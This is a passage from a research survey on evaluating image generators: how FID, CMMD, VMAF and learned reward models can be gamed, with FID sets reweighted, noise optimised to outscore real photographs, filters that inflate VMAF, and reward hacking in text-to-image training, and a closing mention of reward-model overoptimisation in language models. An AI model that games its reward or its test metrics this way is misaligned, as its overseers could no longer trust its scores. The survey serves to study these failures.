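Inception-v3 accepts images of 299 by 299 pixels, so evaluators must shrink larger images before computing FID. Good resizing software blurs an image slightly before discarding pixels, and blurs it more for larger reductions. Without enough blur, fine detail such as hair turns into jagged false patterns, called aliasing. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that the common FID programs for the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow did not adjust the blur to the size of the reduction, whereas the image library PIL did.

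They measured the effect on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs 1,024 pixels wide, and on faces generated by StyleGAN2. For the first two columns of scores below, they shrank the real reference photographs with PIL's bicubic method and changed only the method for the other set. For the last column, they used the same method for both sets.

| Resizing method | FID of the same real photographs | FID of StyleGAN2 faces | FID of StyleGAN2 faces, same method for both sets |
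|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no blur | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Resizing the real and generated faces with different methods adds more than four points to the FID of an unchanged generator. Using the same poor method for both makes the generator look slightly better, probably because aliasing destroys details that differ between the real and generated faces.

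JPEG compression had a larger effect. Parmar and colleagues saved FFHQ photographs at 256 pixels with PIL's default JPEG quality of 75 and compared them with the uncompressed versions. The FID was about 21, although they describe the two versions as perceptually indistinguishable and report a PSNR of at least 39 decibels. Faces generated by StyleGAN2 scored around 3. FID is correct in a sense, since the compressed files differ from the originals in their fine statistics. But anyone who treats FID as a measure of realism would conclude that lightly compressed real photographs are far less realistic than generated ones. Rounding the pixel values to whole numbers changed FID by less than 0.01.

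Compressing a generator's outputs can also improve its score without improving the generator. Parmar and colleagues tested a StyleGAN2 model trained on church photographs that had been stored as JPEG files. Its FID was 4.00, which fell to 3.48 when they compressed its outputs at JPEG quality 87. The generator had only partly learned to reproduce the traces of JPEG compression in its training images, and compressing the outputs added some of them.

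FIDs from two papers are therefore comparable only if both teams used the same resizing code, file formats, reference images and number of images (the last because of the bias described in the previous section). At the time, recent methods on FFHQ typically differed by less than one point, so switching resizing libraries could easily change the score by more than the difference between two methods. Parmar and colleagues showed that the choice of library could also change which training checkpoint a team kept. They released clean-fid, a program that standardises the resizing, but it cannot remove the variation between training runs. Dufour, Efros and Pérez note in *The FID Lottery* (2026) that most papers still report one FID from one trained model and one sampling seed.

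### Damage that lowers FID

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) took pictures from Muse, a text-to-image generator, and converted each into a grid of tokens with VQGAN, a network that represents images using a fixed visual vocabulary. They replaced each token with a random one with probability *p*, then converted the grid back into a picture. At *p* = 0.2 the pictures are visibly damaged, yet FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. They report the same problem with pictures from Stable Diffusion, another generator, and with real photographs from COCO. They resized images carefully throughout, so these failures must have causes other than poor resizing.

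FID does track simpler damage. Heusel and colleagues had shown that it rises with blur and added noise, and Jayasumana and colleagues accept that result. FID fails to track damage to the content of a picture, such as misplaced patches of plausible texture.

Their next test used the generators' own intermediate results. Muse refines a picture over several steps, and each picture visibly improved, but FID rose, which indicates worse images. With Stable Diffusion, FID got worse over the last two of 100 steps. They also varied the number of images and found that FID needed more than 20,000 to give a reliable value.

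To check whether the score changed in the same direction as human judgement, the researchers compared the full Muse model (A) with a version that stopped early (B). Both models generated a picture for each of 1,633 prompts, using the same random seeds so that the content matched. Three raters looked at each pair, and a model won if at least two of them preferred its picture.

| | Model A (full) | Model B (stopped early) |
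|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID<sub>∞</sub> | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is nominally better for all four scores, so FID, KID and FID<sub>∞</sub>, which corrects for sample size, all put the models in the wrong order. The gap in human preference is too large to be chance. But the test compared only one pair of models, and the team had deliberately made one of them worse. The raters also saw images made from a different set of prompts than the COCO captions used for the scores. The result shows that FID can badly contradict human judgment, but not how often this happens with finished generators.

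### CMMD and its limits

CMMD, in the last row of the table, is the replacement that Jayasumana and colleagues propose. It takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with their captions, whereas Inception-v3 learned from about a million images in 1,000 classes. It also replaces the Fréchet formula with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares every image with every other. For real features *x* and generated features *y*, the similarity of a pair is

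$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 10$$

and the score is

$$\text{CMMD} = 1000\left[\frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}\right]$$

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of real and generated images. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the third is twice the average similarity between the sets. If the averages are 0.9960 within each set and 0.9955 between them, the bracket is 0.0010 and CMMD is 1.0. The sums leave out each image's similarity to itself, which keeps the estimate free of the bias that affects FID. In the experiments above, CMMD rose steadily with the number of random tokens, fell as the generators refined their pictures, and gave consistent values with small sets of images.

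In principle CMMD is zero only when the two distributions of features are identical, so it does not share FID's restriction to mean and covariance. In practice much depends on σ, the width of the kernel. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, show that for a wide kernel the formula is approximately

$$\text{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\|\mu_x - \mu_y\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

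and that differences in covariance enter only with a factor of 1/σ⁴. If the CLIP features have length 1, as they usually do when people compare them, no two can be more than 2 apart, and a σ of 10 is very wide. Differences in covariance then carry about a hundredth of the weight of differences in the mean. Two sets of pictures with the same average features but different patterns of variation around that average would have a CMMD close to zero. Jayasumana and colleagues report that the choice of σ had little effect on the trends they saw, but their distortions may all have moved the average.

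Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested a Gaussian kernel similar to CMMD's, with its width set to the median distance between features, on Inception features of small photographs. With 780 images per set, it detected a shift of the mean in all 20 runs but a rotation of the features in only 3 of 20. The rotation kept the mean and total variance but changed the directions of variation. With 10,000 images, the kernel detected the rotation in every run, while KID's kernel still missed it in three of five runs with 20,000. They did not test CMMD itself, but these results suggest that a small sample may be enough for a stable CMMD and still too small to reveal certain differences.

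### The choice of reference photographs

Jayasumana and colleagues attribute FID's failures to the Inception features and the Fréchet formula. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, study how the choice of reference images affects FID. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and varied only the number of denoising steps, from 15 to 50. Pictures made with more steps generally scored higher on ImageReward, a reward model. They then computed FID against six reference collections, using one generated picture per reference image.

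They also computed precision and recall, which mean different things for generators and detectors. For a generator, precision is the share of generated images that resemble the reference images, and recall is the share of reference images that the generated images cover. The last two columns give the fraction of the variation in FID that precision and recall each account for (R²).

| Reference collection | FID as quality improves | R² with precision | R² with recall |
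|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | improves | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | improves | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney pictures) | in between | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | worsens | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Flickr30K | worsens | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| COCO | worsens | 0.68 | 0.83 |

FID improved with image quality when the reference images were all faces, but worsened when they showed all kinds of scenes. Lee and Pak measured the density of each reference collection in feature space, using the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour. Density accounted for about 71% of the variation in trends between collections. The trend still depended on the collection when they replaced the Fréchet formula with KID's, or the Inception features with those of DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels. Better features alone are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

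If additional steps make each picture better but the set less varied, FID may reasonably get worse, because it combines quality and variety in one score. A team that tunes the number of steps by FID on COCO is mistakenly treating it as a measure of quality alone.

The pattern is better supported than the claim that density explains it. A figure like 71% is rough when it comes from only six collections. Density alone would predict a worse trend for MJHQ-30K than for COCO, because MJHQ-30K is less dense, but its trend was better. Most of the effect may come from the difference between the two sets of faces and the other collections. Lee and Pak acknowledge that their single generator may suit some subjects better than others, and no human rated the pictures. Their advice to use concentrated collections such as FFHQ doesn't help a developer whose generator has to draw more than faces.

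### Medical images

A very small area of a medical scan can matter more than the rest. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) edited real brain scans and computed many scores that they call no-reference because none needs a matching original. These included FID, KID, and a version of LPIPS adapted to work without one. They blurred only the edges of tumours in one experiment and altered the brightness pattern inside tumours in another, but almost none of the scores changed.

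The alterations did affect a segmentation network, which marks the tumour's outline. Its quality, measured by the Dice score (twice the area that two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas), fell from 0.948 to 0.845 under the strongest blur and to 0.881 under the strongest brightness change. These scores are estimates from a second network that Deo and colleagues trained to predict segmentation quality. Generated scans need such estimates because they have no true outlines to compare against. The altered scans were real and had outlines drawn by experts, so measuring the Dice score directly would have given stronger evidence.

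FID and KID improved when they should have worsened, both when the team replaced up to 45% of the set with copies of training scans and when it removed every scan with the rarest of three artery patterns. The segmentation test detected neither problem, as predicted Dice stayed between 0.90 and 0.91. A segmentation network can work well on every scan in a set that contains no rare cases, so the task is only a proxy for medical usefulness.

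Deo and colleagues also scored generated scans. For images of blood vessels, a GAN did better than a variational autoencoder, another type of image generator, on several distance scores, but its predicted Dice was 0.67, compared with 0.86 for the autoencoder. They conclude that the scores correlate poorly with the task. They tested three generators on one dataset and two on another, so their results show a few clear contradictions but cannot establish how strong the correlation is in general.

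Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, compared ten checkpoints of the generator StyleGAN3, whose FID fell from 176 to 17 during training. They had 2,616 training photographs of retinas with signs of glaucoma and 78,537 without. For each checkpoint, they generated 75,921 artificial glaucoma images to balance the classes, trained classifiers on the mixture and tested them on real patients' photographs.

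If a lower FID reliably went with a better classifier, Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair, would be near −1. It was +0.69, with about 38 of the 45 pairs of checkpoints in the wrong order. For two diffusion models with seven versions each, τ was −0.24 and −0.14, and neither value was statistically significant. With so few versions, only a very strong relationship would reach significance, so those results leave the question open.

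CMMD did no better, with the same +0.69 for StyleGAN3. *M3-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to score generated radiology images, notes that CLIP was trained on natural images, a plausible reason to distrust it on scans. But Wu and colleagues also tested features from RETFound, a network trained on retinal images, and τ was still +0.64. The later checkpoints may well have produced more realistic retinas, but realism is a different target from usefulness for training a classifier, and in this case the two diverged.

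### Artificial damage and real errors

These experiments cannot show whether the chosen damage resembles the mistakes that current generators make. Random VQGAN tokens scatter errors over the whole picture, and there is no obvious reason to expect that from a generator that has learned which tokens belong together. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski applied their rotations to lists of numbers, and the results may not correspond to any picture. Deo and colleagues had better reason to blur tumour edges, because some generators do produce overly smooth boundaries.

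Stopping a generator early produces real outputs, but nobody would release them. Muse and the Stable Diffusion versions in these tests are also several years old, even in Lee and Pak's 2026 experiments. A newer generator may produce sharp, convincing pictures with a sixth finger or a shadow that falls the wrong way, and a score's response to random tokens is a poor guide to how it responds to such errors. Testing that would require a collection of current generators' mistakes, with human judgements of how serious each one is.

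## Experiments that optimise an image score directly

To test Goodhart's law directly, researchers have to change a system purely to improve its score, then check with human viewers or a held-out score whether the images improved too. Such experiments range from choosing among finished pictures to changing their pixels and retraining the generator, with each step giving the optimiser more freedom.

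### Choosing among finished pictures

FID uses features from the layer just before the Inception classifier's output, so a single linear step turns them into scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) examined how far those classes determine FID. They added one face picture from StyleGAN2 to a set of 49,999 others and traced which parts of the new picture affected FID most. On average, those parts lay outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so the classifier labels a portrait by whatever else it seems to contain, such as a seat belt or a bow tie.

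This suggested a way to lower FID without altering any picture. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues sorted 50,000 real photographs by their most probable class and counted each class. They then went through generated pictures, discarding any whose class had already reached its count, until both sets had the same counts. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five datasets.

In a stronger version of the experiment, the researchers generated 250,000 candidate images and gave each one a weight. If 10% of real portraits showed a tie but only 5% of generated ones did, roughly doubling the weight of the generated portraits with ties would remove the difference. An optimiser adjusted all the weights to minimise the FID of the weighted set. The researchers then drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities, allowing repeats.

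To see whether the pictures had really improved, they computed the same Fréchet distance with features from other networks. ResNet-50 learned ImageNet's classes, as Inception-v3 did, but SwAV learned without labels and CLIP learned from captions. These are the results for faces:

| Feature extractor | Random pictures | Matched class counts | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11%) | 1.78 (−66%) |
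| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 (−9%) | 3.85 (−37%) |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 (−1%) | 1.24 (−13%) |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 (−1%) | 2.64 (−4%) |

The optimised set looked much like the random one, whereas a real improvement of 66% would be obvious to viewers. Artefacts were about as common in the 10% of candidates with the highest weights as in the 10% with the lowest. The team did not run a formal rating study on these sets, so a slight improvement is possible. On pictures of places, where FID fell by 72%, the CLIP distance did fall by 11%.

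KID for the faces dropped by 88%, although nobody had optimised it. A version of KID with a Gaussian kernel, which in principle detects any difference between two distributions of features, dropped by the same amount. Another score computed on Inception features is therefore a poor check on an optimised FID, even if its formula is very different. The experiment illustrates the causal mechanism of Goodhart's law. A generator that draws realistic portraits tends to include ties about as often as real photographs do, but matching that frequency does not make the portraits realistic.

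This can also happen unintentionally. Projected FastGAN is a generator trained against a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell the generator's pictures from real ones and relies on a classifier trained on ImageNet. On faces, Projected FastGAN reached an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, but the team that introduced it found in a human preference study that its pictures tended to be worse and less varied. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of the two generators with roughly equal FID and similar variety. Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces and did much worse than StyleGAN2 on the CLIP distance, in agreement with the human raters. Kynkäänniemi's team believes the discriminator passed information about ImageNet classes to the generator. This is plausible, though the two generators also differ in other ways.

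Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still recommend FID for some purposes. They consider it reliable for detecting failed training and for tracking the progress of a single run. They also think that when tuning a generator's settings lowers FID, the pictures usually improve. Part of this assessment comes from conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generators, which is useful experience but not a controlled comparison. They see the main danger in comparing different architectures or training methods, since one may happen to reproduce the ImageNet classes better.

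### Rewriting the pixels

Chen started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels, and used gradient descent to adjust every pixel until the mean and covariance of the images' Inception features were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The feature extractor stayed fixed. The finished images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for real photographs that Chen had held back. The noise also scored slightly better than the real photographs on KID. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the FID was 31.1 for the optimised images and 76.0 for the real ones.

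Chen's proof covered only lists of features, but these images show that unrecognisable pictures can come close enough to a perfect match to score better than real photographs. This is a strong example of the extremal mechanism, because the optimiser produced images unlike any on which people had compared FID with human judgement.

The small size of the test made this much easier. The real photographs' score of 58.6 is essentially sampling error, and with the usual 50,000 images they would score far lower and be much harder to beat. The optimiser also had more numbers to adjust than to match, with about 6.3 million pixel values (assuming three colour values per pixel) and about 2.1 million means and covariances.

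Chen also scored the noise against the same photographs that had guided the optimisation, so the noise could match accidental features of that sample, which the held-back photographs could not do. Scoring the noise against fresh photographs would show how much of its advantage remains. The experiment shows that FID can rank noise above photographs, but not that a generator's images would become more like noise in ordinary training.

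Chen's proposed remedy is a diagnostic called ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic). It adds up the similarities between all pairs of real images and, separately, between all pairs of generated ones. If both sets come from the same source, these totals should look like the totals after someone shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" at random. ZID checks a weighted sum of the two totals, which responds mainly to a shift in the average, and their difference, which responds mainly to a change in variety. It does this for three definitions of similarity, which gives six deviations measured in standard deviations. For each deviation, *r* is the probability that a normally distributed variable would lie at least that far from zero. With the six probabilities sorted from smallest to largest, the score is

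$$S_{\text{ZID}} = -\log \min\left\{1,\ \min_{i=1,\dots,6} \frac{6\,r_{(i)}}{i}\right\}$$

If one deviation is six standard deviations and the others are close to zero, the score is about 18. So one large deviation is enough to produce a high score, and the others can't cancel it. The noise images scored 17.2 and the held-back photographs 0.86. None of 499 random shuffles of the labels gave a score as high as 17.2.

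ZID also detects a loss of variety much better than FID. Chen compared 100 pairs of feature sets in which one set had lost more variety. ZID gave that set the worse score in all 100 pairs, KID in 64 and FID in 27. The sign of the difference between the two totals can indicate whether a generator's pictures vary too little or too much, but for the noise images the signs conflicted and ZID assigned no direction.

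These results give little evidence of how ZID would behave if it were optimised directly. Chen optimised the noise to match the two statistics behind FID, so ZID was a held-out score. Optimising for ZID might produce images that score well on it, especially since two of its three definitions of similarity are smooth functions of the features. ZID scores also depend on the number of images, so they are comparable only within a fixed protocol.

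### Training the generator

Until recently, hardly anyone trained a generator on FID itself, because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images and a training step handles about a thousand. With 2,048 features, a batch of 1,024 images cannot even show variation in half of the possible directions. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by keeping running estimates of the feature statistics. At step *t*, the running mean is

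$$\mu^{(t)} = \beta\,\mu^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

They update the average products of pairs of features in the same way and compute the covariance from these two estimates. With β = 0.999, a batch's weight halves after about 700 steps, so the estimates draw on a very large number of images. The gradient passes only through the current batch, so only those images have to be processed at each step. For a single feature whose real mean is 0, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the batch mean is 2(1 − β)μ<sup>(t)</sup>, so the accurate long-run estimate determines the direction of the correction. Training at this stage uses only the stored mean and covariance of the real photographs, not the photographs themselves.

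Yang and colleagues applied this to pMF-B, a generator that produces ImageNet pictures in a single pass. FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84 when they estimated the statistics from the current batch alone, but fell to 0.81 when they used the running estimate.

To see what else had changed, they computed Fréchet distances with five other feature extractors. Raw distances in different feature spaces are not comparable, so for each extractor φ they divided by the distance that real photographs get:

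$$\text{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training photographs})}{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{validation photographs},\ \text{training photographs})}$$

The validation photographs are real ImageNet images outside the training set, and their ratio is 1 by definition. FDr⁶ averages the ratio over six extractors: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP. None of the training used CLIP.

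| Version of pMF-B | FID | FDr⁶ | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the distance | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Trained on Inception features | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| Trained on SigLIP features | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| Trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| *Real validation photographs* | *1.68* | *1.00* | *1.00* |

Training on FID lowered the ratio for all five of the other extractors, and Yang and colleagues judged the pictures visibly better than before. But FID fell by 76%, while the average of the other five ratios fell by only about 20%, so most of the gain was specific to Inception features. They add that the pictures did not necessarily look better than those of other generators with FIDs between 1.0 and 1.5.

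Some of the improvement was in variety. In a longer run that reached an FID of 0.77, the generator's recall, which reflects how much of the real variety it covers, rose from 0.52 to 0.67, while its precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Both values are nearly the same as those for the validation photographs, so the generator matched the real distribution more closely despite its lower precision.

Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID, to 7.71, so a team selecting by FID would have rejected this version. Yet its FDr⁶ is much better than that of the version trained on Inception, and Yang and colleagues report that its objects have better structure. Part of the FDr⁶ gain is automatic, because SigLIP is one of the six extractors. The CLIP ratio, which also halved, is fairer evidence, though SigLIP and CLIP were both trained on captioned images and may miss the same flaws.

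Another weakness of FDr⁶ is that it is a plain average of ratios. Before training on the distance, SigLIP and CLIP together accounted for two thirds of pMF-B's total, so a change in their ratios alone can outweigh changes in the other four. Yang and colleagues describe FDr⁶ as a more robust automatic score than FID, but not as a replacement for human evaluation.

In another experiment, FID and FDr⁶ moved in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues took JiT-B, which normally needs 200 passes through the network to generate an image, and trained it on Inception features to do so in one. Its FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but its FDr⁶ worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The worse FDr⁶ may not be an example of Goodhart's law, because the experiment also cut the number of passes, and generating an image in one pass is much harder than in 200. The larger JiT-L, when forced to work in one pass without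 further training, had an FID of 292 and an FDr⁶ of 215. Compared with a starting point like that, training on FID greatly improved both scores.

A better comparison holds the number of passes fixed. When the team converted JiT-B to one pass by training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together, its FID was 1.00 and its FDr⁶ was 5.53. A one-pass JiT-B can therefore score far better than 22.48 on FDr⁶, and the version that scored 22.48 had the lower FID. The same happened with JiT-L, where CLIP was again held out of training. Its CLIP ratio was 25.3 after training on Inception alone and 11.3 after training on all three extractors.

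In a stress test, Yang and colleagues also optimised pMF-B for Inception-based scores, including the Inception Score, with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The Inception Score reached 660, compared with 255 for the original generator and 232 for real validation photographs. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. Although both Inception-based scores improved, the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and FDr⁶ rose to 50.66.

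Comparing the stress test with the milder run shows how much the strength of optimisation matters. pMF-B has 118 million adjustable parameters, many more than there are pixel values in Chen's noise images, yet careful training on FID improved its pictures. That training began with a model that already made recognisable pictures and changed it in small steps, so the model stayed in a region where lower FID and better pictures largely went together. The stress test pushed it out of that region. Because the stress test also added the Inception Score to the objective, it does not show how much of the damage came from the larger steps alone.

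Real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68, and several generators score lower even though nobody trained them directly on FID. Sampling error explains part of the 1.68, but it also affects sets of generated pictures of the same size. For years researchers had kept the designs with lower FIDs, which Yang and colleagues compare to an indirect form of gradient descent. If FID measured realism at scores this low, people would find the best generators' pictures at least as realistic as photographs.

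The team showed 17 people pairs of grids, each with nine pictures of the same ImageNet class, and asked which had the higher visual fidelity. The order was random and the labels were hidden. Across 2,929 votes, participants preferred the trained generators to the original ones in all three families tested. When the team compared three generators with real photographs, participants preferred the photographs to all three. The best of the generators, a large version of pMF, has an FID of 0.77, less than half that of the photographs.

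All the trained generators in this study had learned from SigLIP, Inception and MAE together. The votes support training on several extractors, but participants did not vote on the versions trained on Inception alone. The claim that those versions look better than the originals, but worse than the ones trained on newer features, rests on the researchers' own inspection and on other automatic scores. The study asked participants about fidelity, so it provides little evidence about variety.

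### Video and photo quality scores

Engineers often use VMAF to compare video codecs, the programs that compress and decompress video. Netflix developed this full-reference score with the University of Southern California. A model fitted to viewers' ratings combines several measurements of each frame, and a video's score is the average over its frames. A perfect copy of the original scores about 100. Independent researchers found that VMAF correlates well with viewers' judgements, which made it popular and worth manipulating.

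Two of VMAF's components, VIF and DLM, respond too strongly to added sharpness and contrast, according to Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model*. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019) exploited this by adjusting colour and contrast in four videos. VMAF scores rose by around 5% to 6%, and it made little difference whether the adjustments came before or after compression. The study did not check how the results looked to viewers.

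Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, applied common filters to 618 videos and used a genetic algorithm to tune the filters' settings for the highest VMAF score. The most effective filter evens out the brightness in small areas of the frame, which strengthens local contrast. It raised VMAF by a median of 50% and by as much as 219%. A perfect copy scores about 100, so a filtered version could score far higher. When VMAF rose by more than 50 points, the picture usually looked worse.

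Siniukov and colleagues showed 114 people different versions of six videos in pairs. The filters had raised VMAF by 46% on average, but when an original appeared beside a filtered version, participants chose the original 58% of the time. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the two were mostly indistinguishable, although it also fits a mild preference for the originals. In either case, viewers did not see the improvement that the higher VMAF scores suggested.

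Participants did like one filter, a tone-mapping method that compresses the range of brightness and clearly changes the original, and they gave it their highest ratings. Whether VMAF should score enhanced video higher therefore depends on what it is used for. A streaming service that wants attractive pictures may welcome some extra contrast, but an engineer measuring how faithfully a codec preserves a film does not.

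The developers of libaom, an AV1 video encoder, added an option that tunes its output for VMAF. Siniukov and colleagues cite the developers' results, in which libaom needed 38% less data for the same VMAF with preprocessing, but only 5% less when the developers tuned the compression decisions alone. Most of the apparent saving therefore came from altering the picture before compression. Fora Soft, a software vendor, cites a measurement in which a video scored about 105 with this option and 95.1 without it.

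Netflix responded in 2020 with a "no enhancement gain" version, VMAF NEG, which limits the credit that VIF and DLM can give for enhancement. Netflix recommends NEG for comparing codecs and the ordinary version for judging compression and enhancement together. NEG is harder to manipulate, but Siniukov and colleagues still raised its scores by 5.9% on average, and by up to 23.6%, with a combination of sharpening and brightness correction. The gain exceeded 5% in 15 of 22 videos. In their viewer test, the same combination produced the worst-looking pictures. Netflix has since made NEG the default in a new release, according to *VMAF v1*, thenote.app's summary of the announcement.

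Scores that consist entirely of a neural network, as many recent no-reference scores for photographs do, are easier to attack. An attacker who has the network can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, then change all the pixels at once to move the score in the desired direction. Researchers use the same method to make classifiers mislabel pictures, and it also works on quality networks, often with changes that viewers can barely see.

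Tests with random damage do not reveal this weakness because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, whereas an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 values. Suppose that raising any one of them by a single level, out of 255, moves the score up or down by 0.001, and that these effects simply add. Real networks behave this way only approximately, and only for small changes. Changing every value by one level in a random direction would then typically move the score by about 0.1, while choosing each direction to raise the score would increase it by about 12. For a full-HD frame, chosen changes would have about 2,500 times the effect of random ones.

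Keeping the network secret offers only partial protection, because an attacker who can submit images and read the scores can estimate by trial and error which changes raise the score. Siniukov and colleagues did this with VMAF when they tuned one of their filters, changing each weight slightly in turn and recalculating the score. A laboratory that trains a generator against a quality network doesn't need trial and error, because ordinary training computes the exact gradient at every step. The reward models that many laboratories use to train image generators are quality networks of this kind.

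## Training image generators on predicted human preference

Many laboratories finish training a text-to-image generator by optimising it to score well on a reward model, a network trained on human choices to predict which picture people will prefer. Unlike FID, which compares whole collections of images and ignores the prompt, a reward model scores one picture for one prompt. This makes it a closer proxy for what users want, though training can still exploit its errors.

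### From choices to a score

As Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Naïve PAINE*, developers collect people's preference rankings of images and then train a network to turn a prompt and an image into a single number. The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to link choices to numbers. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, write it as

$$P(x_w \succ x_l) = \sigma(\mu_w - \mu_l), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\mu_w - \mu_l)$$

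where μ<sub>w</sub> and μ<sub>l</sub> are the scores of the chosen and rejected pictures and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) converts the difference into a probability. If the chosen picture scores one point higher, the model gives the human choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With a three-point lead, the probability is 95% and the loss 0.05.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of pictures made for the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every picture made for a castle prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score means little on its own. The loss also keeps shrinking as the gap between two scores widens, and Jin and colleagues object that this can push the scores further apart than the difference between the pictures justifies.

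The common reward models differ mainly in the network they start from. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026), ImageReward uses BLIP, which relates images to text, while PickScore and HPSv2 are adapted versions of CLIP. The newer HPSv3 builds on a language model that also accepts images (a vision-language model) and predicts a distribution of scores.

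### Training on the score

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set out a procedure that several later papers build on. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns random noise into a picture over a series of small steps. Normally the starting noise fixes the result. Liu's team added fresh noise at each step, which gives more varied pictures and gives every step a probability that training can raise or lower. One round of training then works like this:

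1. The generator makes a group of pictures for the same prompt.
2. The reward model scores each finished picture.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and the other steps less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go.
5. A penalty pulls the generator back towards the starting model.

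If four pictures score 20, 21, 22 and 23, the third step turns these into about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Comparing within the group matters because some prompts score higher than others regardless of the generator. When Kim and colleagues made 20 images for each of 50 prompts with several generators, the average PickScore depended more on the prompt than on the generator.

Leaving out the details of the individual steps, the generator's objective is

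$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,c)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

R is the reward for picture x and prompt c, π<sub>θ</sub> is the generator in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the starting model. For these generators, the KL divergence between the two models is a weighted squared difference between the directions in which they would move the picture at each step.

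The multiple β sets the price of drift. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, give the ideal solution, in which the probability of each picture is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose that 1% of the starting model's pictures have a flaw that raises their reward two points above the rest. Perfect optimisation increases their share to about 7% with β = 1, 36% with β = 0.5 and 99.6% with β = 0.2. A small β therefore lets an error in the reward model dominate the output, while a large β preserves the starting model's faults and limits real improvement. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can also fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

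The reward in this objective is calculated for each picture separately, so it does not favour variety. Without the penalty, a generator would maximise its reward by always returning the highest-scoring picture for each prompt.

Engineers can also skip the sampling and comparison and pass the reward model's gradient back through the generator. ReFL, which the ImageReward team introduced, and DRaFT work this way. Attackers use the same gradient information to fool a quality network. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that this makes direct-gradient training more prone to exploiting the reward.

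### How over-optimisation shows

Researchers call this failure reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as reward scores increasing while people judge the images to be worse or to contain undesirable patterns.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton traced how overoptimisation typically progresses in language models. They used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the score from that reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

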